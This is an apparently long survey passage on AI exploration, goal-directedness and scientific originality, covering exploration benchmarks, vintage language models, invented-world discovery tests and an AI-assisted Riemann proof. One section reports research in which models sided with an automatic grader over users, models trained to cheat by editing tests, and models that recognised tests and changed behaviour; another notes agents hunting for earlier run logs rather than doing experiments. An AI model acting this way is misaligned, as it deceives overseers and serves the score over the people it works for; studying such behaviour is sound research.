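The records of how people and models explored are more informative than the scores. Players could restart a world at any time or wait. People restarted every world at least once and tended to repeat their earlier moves afterwards, a sensible way to check what causes what. The models mostly clicked and moved. Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted 31 of the 43 worlds. Models that had triggered more of a world's rules while exploring generally did better on the tests, although this is only a correlation.

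Poor exploration was only part of the problem. The researchers also tested a program that had each world's true rules from the start, and it still did much worse than people. Tolman's distinction between learning and performance applies here too, because a system can have the knowledge a task requires and fail to use it.

### Worlds that contradict the manual

*ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in worlds designed so that remembered facts would mislead them. One is a small programming language whose manual describes the ordinary rules but omits 31 changes for the models to discover. For example, the language alters numbers, so a program that should print 100 prints 127.

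A system gets the manual and ten worked examples. It then has four rounds, without any reward, to write its own programs and see what they print. After each round, the researchers copy the conversation, test the copy on 70 new tasks and then discard the copy, so the system that continues exploring never sees the results.

The table shows results for four of the ten systems in this language. Each explored three times from the same starting point. The last column gives the score when the researchers supplied the complete rules and the system did not explore.

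| System | Best of three | Average | Worst | Given the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 49.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.1% | 79.5% | 73.8% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.0% | 39.7% | 6.2% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 79.0% | 38.7% | 5.7% | 53.8% |

No system scored above 15.7% before exploring. Given the same number of turns to think but no results from the programs, the systems scored at most 11.0%. They therefore learned something from exploring that they could not have got from memory or reasoning, and they could use it on new tasks. This is good evidence that 2026 models can learn without reward, though the worst runs show that some of them did so unreliably.

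Zhang and colleagues also conclude that systems learn more when they design their own experiments, but this result depends largely on which runs are compared. They replayed the experiments from each system's best run, so that it saw the same evidence without choosing it. The median score across the ten systems was 41.2% in these single replays, compared with 67.4% in the best of three original runs. Averaging each system's three original runs instead gives a median of about 43%, close to the replay score. In a second world, based on formal logic, replaying the experiments made almost no difference even by the researchers' own comparison.

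Discovering a rule did not guarantee using it. Systems solved only 73.4% of the tasks for which they had correctly stated every required rule, and 34.6% of those for which they had stated a required rule wrongly. Finding out what a model has learned therefore requires giving it a task as well as asking it. Similarly, Tolman and Honzik could see what their rats had learned only once there was food in the maze.

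### What free exploration is worth

In both benchmarks, the system is told that tests are coming. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked models to explore three text-based worlds freely, without a task, for up to 100 steps. One world is a simulated household full of objects. The researchers had listed the places, objects and possible actions that a competent explorer should discover, and they measured the share that each model found.

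Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5%, GPT-4.1 49.3% and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 28.5%. Ye and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with rewards for completing tasks, and its share fell to 18.8%. Another small model's share fell from 22.2% to 12.6%. Rewarding a model for completing tasks can evidently make it worse at exploring when it has no task. These results are for small models, and other training could affect large ones differently.

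To test whether the exploration was useful, the researchers had each model write notes on what it had discovered. They gave the notes to an untrained Qwen3-4B, which then attempted a task in the same world. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by 8.6 percentage points on average, while Qwen3-4B's own notes lowered it by 2.2 points.

Telling a model to "explore freely" is still an instruction. If the model then explores, the experiment shows that it can learn without reward, but not that it would explore without being told to.

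### Children, students and models left to choose

Children often explore without being asked, which some psychologists see as a basic difference between them and language models. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) describes children as "curious, active, self-supervised and intrinsically motivated" and says the language models of that time lacked these qualities.

*Exploring Exploration* (2020) studied how children explored a maze with or without a goal to find. Without a goal, some children explored only about 22% of the maze, while others explored up to 71%, which suggests that not every child left alone in a new place will map it. With a goal, they searched more systematically, following a path to its end before going back to try another in 96% of their choices, compared with 90% without one. These were early results, and the study compared the children with reinforcement learning agents,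 not language models.

More recent comparisons with language models have used adults. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) compared adults and models in Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to make new ones. Players choose what to combine, but the game still gives them the goal of making as many elements as possible.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) uses a potion-brewing game in which players pick their own goals. On each turn, a player chooses one of six potions and guesses which two or four ingredients make it, and in what order. The only feedback is whether the guess was right. After 144 free turns, the players take an unannounced test on all six recipes and on two new ones that they can work out from the others. A player who found one recipe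 early and brewed it every time would have a nearly perfect record during the game but fail the test.

The 175 human players gradually explored and learned to make different potions, though they received no extra payment or course credit for learning recipes. They varied a lot in how they did it. The researchers ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, 50 times each. Most models either kept using one solution they had found or did surprisingly badly, and runs of the same model resembled one another. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as university students, helped only a little. The main GPT-5 runs used minimal reasoning effort, but GPT-5.4 also differed from people when it played the original on-screen version.

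Brewing the same potion 100 times teaches a player little, but it is a reasonable strategy if success means a full flask. The models may have treated the game's success messages as the thing to collect, whereas the students got bored or curious. The experiment can't show whether the models lacked curiosity or understood the request differently. Distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment that varies the request and the reward independently.

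### Separating instructions, rewards and standing goals

A system that does well in training may be following instructions or seeking reward. It may also have a standing goal, which it pursues regardless of what it is told to do or how it is scored.

Suppose a museum gives an assistant access to its photographs and enough time to write missing captions or correct wrong dates, but not both. The experimenter varies which job the instruction asks for and, separately, which job the assistant believes an automatic grader rewards, giving four conditions. In a fifth condition, the assistant has the same photographs and time but no instruction or grader.

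The table shows what the assistant would do under each explanation, assuming that any standing goal it has is for the photographs to have good captions. The last column gives invented counts of how many runs out of 100 it wrote captions in.

| Instruction | Grader rewards | If it follows instructions | If it seeks reward | If it has a standing goal | Caption runs (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
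| Captions | Captions | Captions | Captions | Captions | 98 |
| Captions | Dates | Captions | Dates | Captions | 76 |
| Dates | Captions | Dates | Captions | Captions | 44 |
| Dates | Dates | Dates | Dates | Captions | 22 |
| None | None | Neither | Neither | Captions | 63 |

To measure the effect of the instruction, the experimenter compares the two conditions that ask for captions with the two that ask for dates:

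$$\frac{98 + 76}{2} - \frac{44 + 22}{2} = 54$$

The effect of the grader comes from the same counts, grouped by what it rewards:

$$\frac{98 + 44}{2} - \frac{76 + 22}{2} = 22$$

This assistant mostly does as it is told, but the grader also has some influence on it. It also has some preference for writing captions, since it wrote them in 22 runs when both the instruction and the grader favoured correcting dates. If it wrote captions 63 times in the fifth condition, corrected dates 7 times and did nothing 30 times, that would look like a standing goal.

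The assistant may favour captions for more ordinary reasons, though. Captions may be easier to write, or the folder of uncaptioned photographs may come first, so the experimenter should make the jobs equally difficult and swap their order. The assistant might also have inferred from half-written captions that the museum wanted them finished. The experimenter could check for this kind of goal inference by leaving half-corrected dates instead.

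Finally, the assistant might have a habit of writing captions. Adams and Dickinson's method can distinguish a habit from a goal. The experimenter could tell the assistant that the museum will replace every caption tonight, which makes new ones worthless. An assistant that wanted the photographs to have good captions should stop writing them, while one with a habit would continue.

### The agent that ran past the coin

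The coin-collecting agent described earlier, which played the video game CoinRun, became the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded. When researchers moved the coin away from the right-hand end of the level in 2022, the agent could still get over obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end.

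CoinRun has no written instructions, so the experiment changed only the rewarded outcome. An agent seeking the coin, or the reward it brought, should have changed course. The agent did not, which rules out both goals but leaves open whether it had a goal of reaching the right-hand end or only a habit of running right. Højmark and colleagues compare this with a 2018 case in which a program trained to detect pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray. That program took no actions in an environment, so a misleading pattern in training can be enough to cause the problem without anything that looks like a goal.

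### Whom a language model tries to please

Language models can read instructions and also have beliefs about graders, so researchers can vary both. Højmark and colleagues did something close to this in the experiment described earlier, in which invented documents changed what OpenAI's o3 believed its grader wanted. The researchers set the grader against someone else, such as the model's users or OpenAI's leadership, and then swapped their preferences. They measured

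$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is how often the model does $f$ when the grader $G$ favours it and the other party $D$ opposes it. The second is how often the model does $f$ when $G$ opposes it and $D$ favours it. A positive gap means the model tends to do what $G$ favours over what $D$ favours.

These two situations correspond to the two middle conditions of the museum experiment, where the gap would be 44 − 76 = −32 points. The gap equals the grader's effect minus the instruction's effect (22 − 54), so a gap of zero could mean either that a model ignores both parties or that it gives them equal weight. Researchers would need the full set of conditions to tell which.

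The researchers had first tried changing one party's preference at a time, but this failed. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law favoured a certain coding style, and the model concluded that the leadership must favour that style too. Similarly, a museum assistant that is told only that the grader rewards dates might reasonably infer that the museum wants dates. Giving the two parties openly conflicting preferences blocks this inference.

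Most of the tests used harmless choices in which neither option is better, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set other parties against each other, such as users against the leadership, the gap between how often the model sided with each changed comparatively little. This control makes it unlikely that the later checkpoints had simply become more suggestible.

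The same method showed a larger gap in two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained both. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points in the model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the first model seems to have learned a broader tendency to satisfy graders.

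A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, while a block of data in the prompt showed that a grader would reward even ones. The checkpoint followed the grader's preference instead of the user's request. Højmark and colleagues chose this example because it was striking, so it shows that such behaviour occurs but not how often. In a wider set of tests that openly stated the grader's preferences, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of cases.

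Most of these tests were short programming tasks, and the o3 checkpoints were intermediate versions, so the results do not measure the models people used in late 2026. They do show that experiments can detect when a model responds more to its grader than to the people it works for.

### Recognised tests and rewarded curiosity

A model that recognises a test can make these experiments misleading. Højmark and colleagues found a model that followed the users' preference over the grader's because it reasoned that graders would reward this. GPT-5.5 also treated a conflict between user and grader as a test, and wrote its code the way the user wanted. In the museum table, such a model would look like a perfect follower of instructions, but it would be responding to the experimenter as a second grader, whose preferences the table leaves out.

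This is why the researchers changed the models' beliefs by training them on documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt. But a more capable model might notice that someone had tampered with its beliefs, or learn the invented facts and fail to recall them during the task. A small gap could then mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or just that training on the documents didn't work.

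Experiments on exploration have a different weakness, because past training may have rewarded exploration itself. Ye and colleagues deliberately rewarded it, alternating ordinary task training with sessions in which Qwen3-4B earned reward for the share of a world it discovered. The model then averaged 77.2% success on tasks, compared with 73.9% after task training alone. Its average rose to 79.5% when it could explore first, while the model trained only on tasks gained nothing from exploring first. *Is this machine playing?* (2026), which studies AI agents that act without fixed objectives, reports that the tendency to play depends on the underlying language model. It suggests strengthening that tendency with methods from research on curiosity, some of which reward a system for finding new things.

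A model with such training could still learn without reward, but its exploring would be weak evidence that it cares about finding things out. An experimenter could test whether it does by removing the value of exploring, as Adams and Dickinson removed the value of the food. The model would be placed in a world it has already mapped completely, beside a door to one it has never seen. A model that explores only out of habit may search the familiar rooms again, while one that wants to learn something new should go through the door.

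## Tests of whether a machine can originate a theory

Originating a theory requires a system to come up with new ideas, whereas it can learn how an unfamiliar world works using only ideas it already has. Doubts that machines could originate anything predate electronic computers. In 1843, the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

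Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him, because he seldom worked out everything that would follow from his instructions. He also asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work did not just come from what they had been taught. If learning from others ruled out originality, Einstein's theories would not be original either. A useful test therefore has to identify what a thinker added to what they learned from others.

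### The Lovelace Test

In 2001, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned Lovelace's remark into a test. A machine passes if its designers cannot explain how it produced something and it can repeat the process, which rules out hardware faults. Bringsjord and Ferrucci's own story-writing program, Brutus, failed because they could trace its plots to the knowledge and rules they had put in.

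The test suits programs that people write line by line, but nobody writes the billions of numbers in a large neural network. If a language model recommends soup instead of salad, its developers usually can't say which numbers led to that choice. If the test requires an explanation that detailed, the model passes, even though recommending soup shows little originality. If a general explanation is enough, such as "the model learned to produce likely text", no language model can pass.

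The result also depends on how well researchers understand networks, because better methods for tracing a network's calculations could turn a pass into a fail without any change in the machine's output. Relativity would be no less original if researchers could fully explain how Einstein's brain produced it, and the same reasoning applies to a machine's theory.

To tell whether a machine originated a theory, testers need to know that the theory wasn't in its training data and that their own request didn't give it away. They can keep the theory out of the training data by excluding everything written after a past date, or by using invented laws of nature that nobody has written about. With either method, the request could still give the theory away.

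### The Einstein Test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the best-known knowledge-cutoff test. In *Fireside Chat* (2026), a transcript of an event at the Indian Institute of Science, he suggested training a system only on material from 1911 or earlier and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. He called this a true test of full AGI and thought that systems were still a few years away from passing it. He has also suggested using a 1901 cutoff to see whether a system could produce the work in Einstein's 1905 papers, which introduced special relativity, the theory that measurements of time and distance depend on how the observer is moving.

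The 1911 and 1901 cutoffs test different abilities. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) recounts how Einstein began work on general relativity in 1907. He realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough region. He published this idea, the equivalence principle, the same year, so a system trained on everything up to 1911 could read it. The system would still have to find the right mathematics, which took Einstein until November 1915. A system with a 1901 cutoff would have to give up the assumption that all clocks keep the same time, which is more of a conceptual leap.

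In May 2026, David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld proposed a fuller procedure, which they call the Einstein Test:

1. The developers tell a testing team how they built and trained the system.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and collects the knowledge that was available before it. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test.
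3. The testers point the system to the problems that scientists of the time could not solve.
4. The system can request experimental results, which the testers supply if scientists of the time could have obtained them. If not, it can propose another experiment, and the testers have it carried out.
5. The run ends when the system announces a solution or gives up. It passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or supersedes it.

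The five researchers warn that the guidance in the third step could steer the system towards the answer, and their own example shows how easily this happens. For special relativity, they suggest challenging the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, or the behaviour of light. But time dilation was a prediction of the theory that nobody had observed in 1905, so a system asked to explain it would already have been given the most surprising part of the answer.

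The fifth step is too strict, because the run also ends if the system confidently gives a wrong answer. Einstein would have failed this test on general relativity. In 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a version with the wrong equations, and Einstein believed that only details remained. They had considered equations close to the right ones but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption. A fairer test would let a system continue after a mistake without pointing out the mistake, because doing so would give it another hint.

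### Models trained only on old text

A knowledge-cutoff test requires training a model from scratch on old documents. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a "vintage" language model that has 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, including the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and the theoretical computer Turing described in 1936, but report no results.

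Researchers tested whether vintage models, which are trained only on old text, could learn to program in Python from a few examples. The models had 100 tries at each problem, and all their correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best case, a model called talkie saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. That suggests some grasp of inverse operations, but it falls far short of originating an invention such as the helicopter.

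Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on text from before 1900. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes his project, Machina Mirabilis, as an attempt at Hassabis's test. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-1900 with other models on multiple-choice questions in school science. On the harder set, the base version of GPT-1900 got 23.9% right, about the same as guessing. Talkie got 35.6%, and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, got 51.6%.

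A model that struggles with school science is unlikely to discover relativity. Its failure may be due to its size or the quality of its training text, so it is weak evidence about language models in general. Comparing a vintage model with a modern one would help to separate these causes. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of the vintage model talkie, with the same design but using text from the web. If a modern twin that had read about relativity still couldn't work through the derivation, a vintage model's failure to find the theory would provide no evidence about originality.

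Making vintage models much larger will be difficult because the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The Olmo 3 models used up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the first stage of training. Old text also has to be transcribed from paper, and because conventional machine transcription makes errors, a model trained on its output learns 30% as much as it would from human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70%.

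A success would raise the opposite worry, that the answer had leaked into the training text. Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, despite its 1930 cutoff. Luo and colleagues filtered the training text for their model, TypewriterLM, to exclude anything after 1913, but the model still had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to publications that appeared over many years but were catalogued under the date of the first volume. A physics journal that began before 1911 could bring general relativity into a 1911 collection in the same way.

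Luo and colleagues also measured leakage by asking the models about 1,744 historical events. No model gave the right year and correct further details for more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. But even for events before their cutoffs, the figures were only 34.5% for talkie, 6.2% for TypewriterLM and 5.6% for GPT-1900. Models that recall so little may have been trained on much more modern text than these questions reveal, and one leaked page about relativity could be enough to spoil the test.

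Modern ideas can also enter when developers teach a vintage model to answer questions. Levine and colleagues began with old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, but then used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers. After this stage, an earlier version of talkie wrote in the numbered lists typical of modern websites. Hla's model learned from answers that a modern language model had written freely. Luo and colleagues accepted an answer only if all its words, apart from a short list of function words, came from a historical passage. If a modern judge rewarded a model's physics answers for being correct, reinforcement learning could push the model towards relativity even if its training text contained no leaks.

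The prompt can also give away part of the discovery. Suppose testers tell a vintage model that dim violet light knocks electrons out of a metal while bright red light does not, and ask what this means for the nature of light. The testers have already picked out the important observation from the thousands that puzzled physicists at the time, so a model that answers that light comes in packets has done much less than Einstein did. They could check how much the prompt helped by also giving the model puzzles from the period that turned out to have ordinary explanations, because a model that proposes a radical new theory for every puzzle has not shown much insight.

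### Discovering invented laws

Tests set in invented worlds avoid the problem of answers leaking from the training data. *ExplorationBench* used such worlds mostly to test whether a system could find changes to familiar rules, but other researchers have tried to make systems build a whole theory.

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert, an AI scientist built by the British research funding agency ARIA. Albert investigates five simulated worlds, based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth, and three to six instruments for experiments. One copy of a language model explores, another proposes hypotheses, a third chooses which to test, and a fourth carries out the experiment. The cycle repeats for up to 24 hours.

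With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found only two of the chemistry rules but all the causal ones. It found at most three of the five rules in each of the ecology, genetics and physics worlds with either model, and some rules were not found with any model.

These figures are for the best of three attempts, and ARIA did not deduct points for wrong rules. A system could therefore improve its score by proposing many rules without knowing which to believe, as a scientist must. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, so ARIA isolated each run. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead uses real discoveries, rewritten as puzzles without the usual technical terms. This makes recall harder, but a model may still recognise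 a famous idea.

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave models 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of events in a world with different physical laws from ours. In one world, force determines an object's speed instead of its acceleration, so a block moves at full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops as soon as they let go. The second follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster. In the third, every measurable quantity, such as the swing of a pendulum or the heat of a cup, shrinks by 1% per second.

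The models had to infer the rules, restate them precisely, predict new events and then look for mistakes in their own work. Each stage took place in a new session, where the model saw only the previous written answers. The table shows how many of each model's five attempts passed every required stage. The final review did not count towards a pass.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
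|---|---|---|---|
| Force determines speed | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Everything decays | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these failures had little to do with discovery. In the first world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions all five times, but failed three times because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. If organisation did not count, the three models together would have passed nine of the 15 attempts in that world instead of six. The models also failed if they used banned words such as "friction", even to say that there was none. Gemini's failures were more serious, because in four of its five attempts it reintroduced ordinary physics.

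In the decaying world, familiar ideas can interfere with calculation. The models always predicted the right direction of change, but 23 of their 60 numerical predictions were wrong, most often because they assumed that the decay applied to energy. If a spring starts with a swing of 20 cm and the swing shrinks by 1% per second, it measures $20 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 7.3$ cm after 100 seconds. If the energy shrinks by 1% per second instead, the swing shrinks more slowly, to $20 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 12.1$ cm, because energy depends on the square of the swing. A model could state the new law correctly and still calculate with the old one. When an attempt contained a mistake, the model missed it on review at least two-thirds of the time.

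Newer models did better on a harder test. In *Unsatz*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) had a computer generate 80 systems and gave AI agents a limited budget for experiments. The agents had to decide what each system contained, including any hidden quantities, and write equations for it. A separate program then worked out the numbers in the equations. To pass, an agent's theory had to predict the results of experiments unlike those the agent had carried out, such as much longer runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the other seven models each solved between 17 and 24.

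One system represents two populations of organisms that compete through two hidden resources. The agent can measure the populations but not the resources. GPT-6 Astra worked out that there were two resources, compared theories with one and two, and submitted a theory that predicted unseen experiments well enough to pass. Mendel similarly proposed hereditary factors that he could not see. However, the agent could request readings of hidden quantities, which revealed how many there were. Its theory was also wrong about which population used up which resource, so accurate predictions did not guarantee a correct explanation.

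Most failed investigations had enough data to succeed. In 55% of them, the separate program could pass when given the true form of the equations and the data from the agent's own experiments. Agents often revised their theories to fit the data they already had and ended up with worse predictions. In one case, the revised theory fitted the old data much better but predicted that a population would grow without limit.

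Ji and colleagues also tested whether a correct theory of one system helped agents solve a second system that shared a mechanism with it. Agents that started with a correct theory solved the second system in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for the others. The theory made no clear difference when the second system did not share the mechanism. This suggests that the agents applied the idea where it was relevant, as scientists do, and did not just benefit from extra help.

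These are good examples of systems forming theories that were not in their training data. However, the benchmark supplied the language for writing equations and a fixed set of mathematical functions, so an agent could combine these in new ways but could not invent a new kind of mathematics.

### Whether language models can form explanations

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models could not have invented general relativity because they lack abduction, the forming of explanatory hypotheses. He takes the term from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished it from deduction and induction. Suppose a village baker puts rye in all her bread:

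- Deduction: a customer who knows this buys a loaf from her and concludes that it contains rye.
- Induction: a customer who doesn't know it buys 20 loaves, finds rye in each one and concludes that she always uses it.
- Abduction: a man finds a rye loaf on his doorstep and guesses that the baker left it there.

Zahavy's argument has four steps:

1. Einstein could not have reached general relativity by induction, because Newton's theory fitted almost all the data. The one known exception was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet.
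2. He could not have reached it by deduction, because deduction starts from axioms and he had to find new ones.
3. He therefore needed abduction, which he carried out by imagining what it feels like to fall or accelerate.
4. Language models have no physical experience to draw on, so they cannot make the same leap.

He thinks that systems could overcome this by experimenting inside realistic simulations of the physical world. He accepts that a language model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. AI systems have since settled famous mathematical conjectures, some by finding counterexamples. On his account, a model might pass much of Hassabis's 1911 test without making the leap, because the equivalence principle had already been published.

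The evidence contradicts the general claim that language models lack abduction. Zahavy himself says that the original ARC puzzles require an abductive leap, because each gives too few examples for induction. Even a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, can now solve most of them. GPT-6 Astra's theory of hidden resources also fits Peirce's description of abduction, since it explained a surprising result by proposing an unseen cause.

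The narrower claim is that inventing a physical theory requires imagined physical experience. Einstein's recollections are evidence that he worked this way, but not that it is the only way. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026), by contrast, argues that if systems based mainly on language keep deriving new results and extending theories, scientific reasoning may not need an explicit model of the world. The invented worlds offer some support for this, because the models solved them through text, but the laws of these worlds are far simpler than general relativity.

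Zahavy's point about data is harder to answer. In the invented worlds, an agent can see when its predictions are wrong and keep revising its theory. Einstein had almost no wrong predictions to correct. He was bothered by a conflict between theories. Newton's gravity acted instantly across empty space, while electromagnetism worked through fields. Zahavy thinks an AI system could find such a conflict, much as it finds a bug in a program, but doubts it could choose the new axioms that would resolve it. None of the experiments described here tests this. Researchers could test it with an invented world in which two theories each fit all the available data but contradict each other.

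Shalyt and colleagues agree that AI systems have not reproduced the way Einstein worked, but they attribute this to a lack of judgement rather than a lack of creativity. They point out that a system can easily produce novel ideas if it searches widely enough, but judging which ones are worth years of work is difficult. Scientists rarely write down how they make this judgement, so models have little to learn it from, and much of their training rewards answers that most people would find plausible. By the researchers' count, AI has found new solutions and equations in physics but has never successfully introduced a new principle or mathematical framework.

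These tests could also help explain future failures. If AI systems could rediscover relativity from old text and find simple theories in invented worlds, yet still produced no comparable theory of the real world, the obstacle might lie in physics itself, because the remaining theories might be too complex to find or impossible to test.

### Answers without a given question

Nearly all of these tests give the system a problem to solve. The Einstein Test points it to the unsolved issues of the period, Albert's job is to find hidden rules, and the agents in *Unsatz* are given certain measurements to predict. The systems may have to choose experiments and ask smaller questions, but someone else has decided what needs explaining. Success is therefore better evidence of an ability to find new answers than new questions.

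Einstein's work on general relativity began in 1907, when the physicist Johannes Stark commissioned him to write a review of special relativity, which applies only to steady motion. Einstein wrote the review, but he also wanted to know whether the principle of relativity could cover accelerated motion, and that question led him to gravity. Testers could give a vintage model only Stark's commission. They would then have to judge whether any question the model raised was worth pursuing, and for questions that physicists never pursued, they would have no known answer to check against.

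## What AI research results show about choosing problems

Einstein began working on gravity by asking a question that went beyond what Stark had commissioned him to write about. AI systems also do original research now, and in autumn 2026 they solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The proofs could not have been in the training data, because nobody had found them yet. Whether these results show that AI can choose problems depends on which parts of the research the AI did.

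Leonhard Euler's work on the bridges of Königsberg shows the difference between solving a stated problem and choosing a new one. People in the city wondered whether they could take a walk that crossed each of its seven bridges exactly once. In 1736, Euler proved that they couldn't by ignoring everything on the map except which pieces of land each bridge joined, an idea that nobody had given him. He then chose to work out a rule for any number of bridges, though nobody in Königsberg needed one, and this led to the branch of mathematics now called graph theory.

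### What a proof checker specifies

Few tasks are specified as completely as proving a theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November 2026, volunteers certified it within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that experts had vetted the statement, the code compiled, the theorem proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

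The comparison with Mathlib prevents someone from defining "prime number" in an unusual way, proving something easy about the numbers that fit, and calling the result the Riemann hypothesis. With that safeguard, a developer can use the checker's verdict as a reward signal, with 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else, and a system has little opportunity to get the 1 without proving the intended statement.

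Such a reward doesn't help a system find the proof, just as a combination lock opens for the right numbers but gives no hint otherwise. A thief can try all 1,000 settings of a three-digit lock, but if a proof takes 100 steps and each step offers ten reasonable choices, there are $10^{100}$ routes to try. A system needs ideas to narrow the search, and for a famous problem the well-known ideas have usually failed already. A completely specified task can therefore leave plenty of room for origination.

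The idea needed to solve a problem may be a new use for an old technique. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) describes how an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about points in a plane. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. With four points, the corners of a square give four such pairs, but two equilateral triangles that share a side give five. The model found large arrangements with more pairs than Erdős had thought possible. It used existing tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem.

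Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, which the checker doesn't measure. Alpöge's first version of the Riemann proof ran to about 17 million lines, and a version posted five days later had 76,000, but a checker accepts both. Jeannot compares the general problem to chess, where people trust a computer's move because the computer wins, even when grandmasters can't explain it.

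### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. The standard formula for estimating this gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 when the limit is a million.

Alpöge chose the problem long before AI could help with it. Since his student days, he had planned to try to solve it eventually, and he had studied every technique he thought might help.

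He also chose the general approach, which descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem about equations with finitely many possible solutions. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every one of them. A polynomial of degree 100 can have at most 100 zeros, so there can be at most 100 solutions. The method is strong because it counts zeros with multiplicity, which means that a repeated zero counts more than once. For example, $(x-3)^2$ has a double zero at 3. If a polynomial of degree 100 has a tenfold zero at every solution, there can be at most ten solutions.

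Multiplicity is hard to transfer to prime numbers because mathematicians normally detect it by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge combined two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guided the work to a real setting that resembled it. That led him and Claude to try a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each lift imitating some multiplicity. For a sum over the numbers up to $X$, Claude proposed a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, so a sum up to a million would need 1,000. Alpöge said this suggestion was the one most likely to astonish other mathematicians, and that Claude had left him far behind by the end.

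The division of labour was therefore quite clear at the start and less so later. Alpöge has little mastery of some of the mathematics Claude used and relied on Claude's summaries to describe those parts, so his account is least reliable where Claude contributed most.

Mathematicians are still working out which ideas in the proof are new. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, confirmed the Lean proof with his own computer checks and began writing a guide for human readers. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the guide's second draft is 265 pages long and lists the published results that the proof uses. The draft still relies on 13 statements that the Lean version covers but that nobody has yet proved in ordinary mathematical prose. Alpöge expects others to find much shorter arguments, which would make it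 easier to separate the new ideas from the old.

### VP ≠ VNP and Navier–Stokes

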